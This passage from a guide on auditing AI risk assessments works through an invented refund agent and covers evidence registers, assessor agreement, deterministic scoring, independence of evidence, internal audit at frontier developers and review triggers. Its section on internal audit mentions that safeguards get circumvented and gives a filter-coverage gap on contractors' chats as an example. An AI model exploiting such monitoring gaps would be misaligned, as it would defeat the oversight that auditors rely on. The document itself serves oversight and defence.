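| Trace a rating to its evidence | Description of the system, harm pathways, written reasons, all test results including failed runs |
| Reach the rating again | Version of the framework, rating scales, formulas, list of assumed controls |
| See who decided | Names of the assessor, owner and approver, with dates and any disagreement |
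| See what has changed | Earlier ratings, and a log of changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions and controls |

Providers may delete some of these records before an audit. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years but the automatic logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. An auditor who came after a year might find documentation of how the system was supposed to work but no logs of what it did.

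Srivastava proposes a register with one entry for each piece of evidence that a decision relies on. The entry below adapts that format to the refund agent's order-record check. The names, dates, versions and test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The check lets through at most 1% of wrong payments |
| Rating that relies on it | Remaining loss from ordinary wrong payments: at most €800 a year |
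| Threshold | 1% at 95% confidence, set on 5 October 2026 |
| Test | 299 deliberately wrong payments in a test copy, 12 October 2026 |
| Result | None got through; upper limit 1%; no other runs |
| Versions tested | Agent 3.2, check 1.4, supplier's September model |
| Not tested | False entries in the returns log; valid payments wrongly blocked |
| Tested by | Engineers on the refund project |
| Verified by | Internal audit, 26 October 2026 |
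| Owner of the check | Head of payment systems |
| Depends on | Check's code and returns log (critical); language model (peripheral) |
| Review by | 12 January 2027 |
| Expires | 12 April 2027 |
| Decision that relies on it | Permission for the agent to pay refunds, until 12 April 2027 |

An auditor can now recalculate the limit from the 299 clean trials and multiply it by the inherent loss of €80,000 to get €800. The €80,000 needs its own entry, because it depends on a test of how often the agent makes wrong payments. The auditor can see from the "not tested" row that the €800 doesn't cover losses from criminals who put false returns in the log, and that nobody has counted how many honest customers the check blocks.

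### How often assessors agree

It is hard to get consistent ratings from the same evidence. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 "skills" (add-on abilities for AI agents that do medical research) and gave the same rank to only 28 (37%). Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes.

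Other groups have agreed far more often. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated the severity of threats with a detailed rubric. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original assessor's. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports of AI evaluations. When two people scored the same item, they gave it the same score in 333 of 390 cases (85.4%).

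These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be strictly ranked. But the groups with high agreement applied a rubric to threats or scored what a report contained, while the groups with low agreement judged whether something was good or safe. Practice may also help, though none of the four studies tested its effect separately. The eight security raters each worked through two examples first, whereas the medical experts had no shared reference examples to calibrate their scores.

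The 92.3% may also overstate how much the raters agreed. They answered 21 questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band, so two raters could answer several questions differently and still end up in the same band. The figure is not corrected for agreement by chance, which would be high if most of the threats belonged in one band.

A better rubric won't remove every disagreement. The mental health experts held different views of what an AI system should do at all, rather than simply reading the same standard carelessly. Averaging their scores would produce a number that none of them believed. Two assessors of the refund agent might similarly disagree about a customer who missed the deadline while in hospital. One might consider refusing the refund a harm, while the other might consider it a fair application of the policy. The file should record both views,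 and the person accountable for the policy should choose between them.

Other disagreements show that a definition is too vague. If one assessor calls 500 wrongful refusals "minor" and another calls them "moderate", the retailer could add a rule that any harm to more than 100 customers a year is at least moderate. It should have two people rate the agent separately before they discuss it, so that it can see where they interpret the definitions differently.

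An organisation might use an AI model as one of the raters. *MedSkillAudit* suggests that an automated rater is credible for a first check if it differs from the experts about as much as they differ from each other. This is a low standard when the experts agree on the rank only 37% of the time, because an automated rater could meet it and still be wrong about most of the skills. A better test would use cases with known answers, such as refund systems whose failures the retailer has already found.

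### Calculating ratings by fixed rules

If assessors reach different ratings from the same evidence, an organisation can let a program do the last step. New South Wales does this with its built-in scoring. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, go further by proving properties of the rules themselves. Their method covers deliberate attacks, not accidents:

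1. The assessor looks in specified files for evidence of each control and scores it from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A control with no evidence gets 0.
2. A program combines these scores into a strength for each defence.
3. For each attack technique, the program works out from the defences how feasible the attack is, again from 0 to 3.
4. The system's owner rates the impact of a successful attack separately, on the same scale.

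The techniques and defences come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, and others can substitute for one another, so the formula takes the weakest mandatory control and the strongest substitute:

strength of a defence = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the substitutes score 0 and 2, the strength is 1. If any core defence against an attack has a strength of 0, the program gives that attack the maximum feasibility of 3.

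The organisation keeps all the rules in one versioned file. Each report includes a digital fingerprint of that file, so an auditor can rerun the assessment with the same rules.

Huang and colleagues then used a solver, software that searches every allowed combination of scores for a counterexample. They checked four properties: results always stay between 0 and 3, every set of scores produces a result, the program applies its rules in the right order of priority, and strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. All 302 checks passed.

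They also tried the method on five open-source AI projects, using 15 of their 62 controls because public code contains no evidence of the rest. In a hypothetical test, they raised up to eight controls in each project to the top score. The total risk score fell by 7% to 18%, but in every project at least one attack stayed at maximum feasibility. They then added two real controls, an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan, to copies of two projects. In each copy, one attack out of 54 dropped from level 1 to level 0, a small effect that an auditor can trace to particular files.

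### Why a reproducible rating can still be wrong

The program always produces the same result from the same scores, but people assign the scores. When a second assessor scored two of the projects, the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores (60%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Their scores differed by more than one level in only one case, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

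Their own rules give some reason to doubt that. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. A 0 can push an attack to maximum feasibility, so a difference of one level may matter a lot in those cases. In one project, the two assessors scored the code scan 0 and 2. Many disagreements arose when a document described a control but no file showed that anyone enforced it. This is also the difference between a "present" control and an "observed" one.

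The rules can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues tested a stricter version in which no control could substitute for another. All five projects then got the worst possible score, before and after the hypothetical improvements. That result was reproducible but no help in choosing between the projects. The four formal properties don't prevent this, since a program whose rules rated every system "high" could satisfy them all.

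Rules may also treat missing evidence as a missing control. A company that keeps its incident plan in a private folder scores 0 for that plan if the assessor sees only its public code. This is cautious, but the rating then partly measures how much the company publishes.

Setting thresholds also involves judgment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use fixed rules to convert test results into grades. In their example, based on published benchmark results, an old version of GPT-4 disclosed private email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts showed it more examples of doing so. Their scale turns these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst one determines the grade, an E. For addresses that a model memorised in training, however, the top severity starts at 30% instead of 60%, because the user does not know the data is there. A rate of 51% would then score 5 instead of 4.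 This choice is defensible, and they call the scale a first attempt, but someone with other values could set different thresholds and get equally reproducible grades.

Reproducibility is still useful because it lets an auditor find mistakes in a rating. A critic can only disagree with a rating that came from an unrecorded discussion, but if the rating came from written rules, the critic can identify which score or threshold is wrong and work out how it affects the result.

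The organisation also has to compare a rating with what actually happens to find out whether it is right. The retailer expects at most ten ordinary wrong payments a year to get past the order-record check. If staff find 40 such payments in the first six months, the estimate is wrong, even if auditors can reproduce it.

### How independent the evidence is

Srivastava grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence on a scale from I0 to I3:

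| Level | Who produces the evidence | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system | Engineers on the refund project |
| I1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Testers who also report to the head of payments |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal audit, reporting to the board |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A testing laboratory that gets the same fee whatever it finds |

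Hiring someone from outside the company isn't enough for I3. A consultant who hopes to sell the retailer a new fraud screen has an interest in finding the old one inadequate, and one who wants next year's contract may prefer to find nothing wrong.

Independent evidence can still be wrong, because an outsider with ten days may miss a weakness that every engineer on the project knows about. Srivastava's hypothesis that independent testing finds failures that self-assessment misses is plausible but untested. It is probably best for the engineers to run the tests and for someone independent to choose some of the cases and check the results. The level of independence should also rise with the possible harm. In the US insurance tool, an insurer's own low rating can end a regulator's inquiry, so a decision with large consequences may depend on I0 evidence.

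### Four responsibilities in the EU code

An independent auditor is of little use if nobody has to act on the findings. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers who is responsible for managing systemic risk at a developer that signs it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission's department for digital policy, analyses its three measures. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to allocate four responsibilities. The retailer isn't covered by the code, but it could divide the work in the same way:

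| Responsibility | What it involves | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the organisation manages the risk | Board |
| Ownership | Managing the risk itself | Refund manager |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owner and checking that the process works | Risk team |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | Internal audit |

Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture. DG CNECT concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it thinks most needs clarification, and supplies a detailed checklist.

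Separating these jobs matters most when one person would otherwise do two of them. If the refund manager both owned the risk and gave the board assurance about it, the board would hear only from someone whose project depended on a favorable answer. A small company may not have four separate teams, but it can at least have someone other than the risk owner provide the assurance.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

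Large companies usually give the assurance role to internal audit, a department that examines the company's own controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside testers now examine particular capabilities and safeguards at frontier developers, but there is little evidence that anyone independent checks a developer's governance as a whole, or how its staff use models before release.

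They distinguish audits by subject, and expect the results to go out of date at different speeds:

| Subject of the audit | Example | How fast the results go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters block dangerous requests? | Fast | High |
| The surrounding systems | Does monitoring cover every route to the model? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a release? | Slowly | Low |

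Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but new ways to get around its safeguards soon make the results obsolete. Audits of the surrounding systems can find failures that no test of the model would reveal. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on contractors' chats, and an auditor could have found this gap by listing the routes to the model and checking for a filter on each.

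Gomez and colleagues favour mixed staffing, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need, which makes leaks less likely than if an outside firm did everything.

The main objection is that an internal auditor still works for the company. Fast-moving, founder-led firms may not tolerate a department that delays a release, and few auditors understand frontier models. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They analyze options and present no evidence that internal audit has made an AI developer safer. Reporting to the board is still better than reporting to the head of the product, and an internal auditor can see records that an outside tester may never get.

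### Standards for auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Internal auditors in any industry can follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which cover matters such as independence and the quality of evidence.

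These standards can help in choosing an auditor, but they don't specify how accurate an AI risk rating has to be. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Anyone who hires an auditor should therefore specify the work in the contract, for example by asking the auditor to recalculate three residual risk ratings and repeat one control test.

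### What public auditors found

Public auditors examining governments' use of AI have often found missing assessments and unclear rules. In October 2026, Virginia's state watchdog reported that the state had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). Without such guidance, agencies have no common method for auditors to check them against.

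The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO called for action on skills gaps and on the quality of the IRS's information. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that an agency can add AI systems faster than it assesses them.

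The US Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate GAO report from October. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. In three, they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

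Ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are among the 378, and the answers came from a survey rather than tests of the systems. But not knowing who monitors a system is itself a finding. GAO recommended that the department define the roles and responsibilities in its forum for resolving such issues and specify how often the forum should meet.

### Fixed review dates and reviews after a change

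Even a sound assessment covers only the system that the assessors tested, which may soon change. An organisation can review its evidence on fixed dates, after particular events, or both.

A fixed review date is easy to plan for and to audit, but a sudden change can go unnoticed until that date. Suppose the retailer reviewed its agent once a year, and the day after a review an update raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%. Unless complaints revealed the problem, the agent would wrongly refuse about 500 more customers before the next review. If the update triggered a test within a week, the agent would wrongly refuse only about ten more before the test.

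This problem is more extreme for frontier developers. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release three models between annual audits.

Reviewing the assessment only after a known change can miss gradual changes that nobody announces. For example, fraudsters learn what the agent accepts, and a human reviewer who was careful in the first month may be approving everything by the sixth.

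Srivastava therefore has the organisation review each piece of evidence on its review date or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. For the most serious and least controlled risks, his default is to retest controls every month and limit permission to use the system to 90 days. For the least serious, both periods are a year. These figures are illustrations, not results of research, so an organisation should justify its own.

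### What a model update does to the evidence

If every change invalidated all the evidence, the retailer would have to repeat every test each time its supplier corrected a small fault. Srivastava's register avoids this by recording what each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then depends on that link and on the size of the change:

| Size of the change | If the link is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
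|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a deadline, but it can't support a new decision. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim.

Suppose the supplier replaces the refund agent's language model with a new generation, which is a major change:

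| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes wrong payments in 2% of requests and wrongful refusals in 1% | Critical | Invalid |
| The human reviewer misses 20% of wrong payments | Relevant | Retest |
| The order-record check misses at most 1% of wrong payments | Peripheral | Review |
| The daily limit stops payments above €30,000 | None; it depends on the payment server | No effect |

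Replacing the model invalidates the error rates, because the new model will make different mistakes. The reviewer also needs retesting, because the new model may explain its wrong decisions more convincingly. The order-record check runs outside the model, so someone only has to confirm that the new model's errors resemble the ones the check was tested on. The payment limit works the same way whichever model requests the payment.

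The €800 estimate of residual loss is no longer valid because the €80,000 used to calculate it came from the old error rate. The test of the check is probably still valid. If the new model made wrong payments in 4% of requests, the inherent loss would be €160,000 and the upper bound on the residual loss would be €1,600. The retailer also no longer knows whether the agent wrongly refuses 100, 500 or 2,000 customers a year.

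Under Srivastava's rules, the claims about error rates return to "unresolved", and the approver must review the agent's permission. The retailer can avoid an interruption by testing the new model on past requests before it goes live, if the supplier lets the retailer keep the old one until then.

The method works only if the retailer describes the links honestly. A team that wants to avoid retesting could call every link peripheral, and no rule prevents this. Srivastava guards only against blank entries, by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch when evidence has no recorded links. An auditor should therefore challenge a few of the links, especially those of controls that themselves use a language model.

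Suppliers can also describe a large change as a small one, and many small changes can add up. Twelve successive patches would not change the result of the reviewer's test, even though the agent might by then behave quite differently. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set a limit, so the retailer could treat every fifth patch as a major change. Nobody has yet shown that a large organisation could keep such a register accurate for hundreds of systems.

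### Triggers in current frameworks

Most frameworks name some event that requires a new look at the assessment, and several also set a date:

| Framework | Fixed date | Change or event |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None; risk management continues throughout the system's life | A substantial modification requires a new check that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| EU code of practice | The developer's framework at least every 12 months | Sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |
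| ISO/IEC 42001 | At intervals the organisation plans | Significant changes |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Before launch, then on a schedule | A change in what the system does or its scope |
| California's law on frontier AI | The developer's framework at least once a year | Publication within 30 days of a material change to the framework |
| R-BED | After 90 to 365 days at most, depending on the risk | A changed component, an incident or near miss, a crossed threshold, gradual drift or wider authority |

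Words such as "substantial", "significant" and "material" are open to interpretation. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model in the retailer's refund agent might or might not meet a similar test. The retailer should list in advance the changes that will prompt a reassessment, such as a new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit, or a 20% rise in complaints about refusals.

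The list should also include the response to each event. Srivastava suggests repairing a system after repeated near misses. If a control fails a retest, a higher authority should decide what to do. If that control was the only barrier against a serious harm, use of the system should stop.

### Failures to look for

An auditor with little time could start with the lowest residual ratings, because they let a system run with the least scrutiny. For each one, the auditor asks for the test that justified the reduction. If the file contains only a supplier's brochure or a sentence such as "controls are effective", the evidence is missing and the rating should return to its level before controls.

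Copied text is easy to find by searching several files for the same sentences. Some repetition is legitimate, for example when two systems share a payment server. Bad signs include reasons for a rating that mention a tool the system doesn't have, and test results older than the version they supposedly cover. A team that copied the refund agent's file for a new agent that books hotel rooms might leave in the €200 limit and never notice that a single booking can cost €3,000.

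The auditor can find systems running on expired approvals by comparing the expiry dates in the inventory with the systems' activity logs. If the refund agent's permission ended on 12 April and the agent paid refunds on 13 April, it was running without approval. The auditor should also check for routine extensions, because an approver who renews 60 permissions in one afternoon probably hasn't read the evidence for them.

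Controls without owners are harder to spot in a file, because the form may still name someone who left a year ago. The auditor can contact the named owner of each important control and ask when it last failed. For the daily report of unusual payments, the auditor could ask to see yesterday's copy and check what staff did about it. If the report goes to a mailbox that nobody opens, the retailer has been relying on a control that can't stop any payments.
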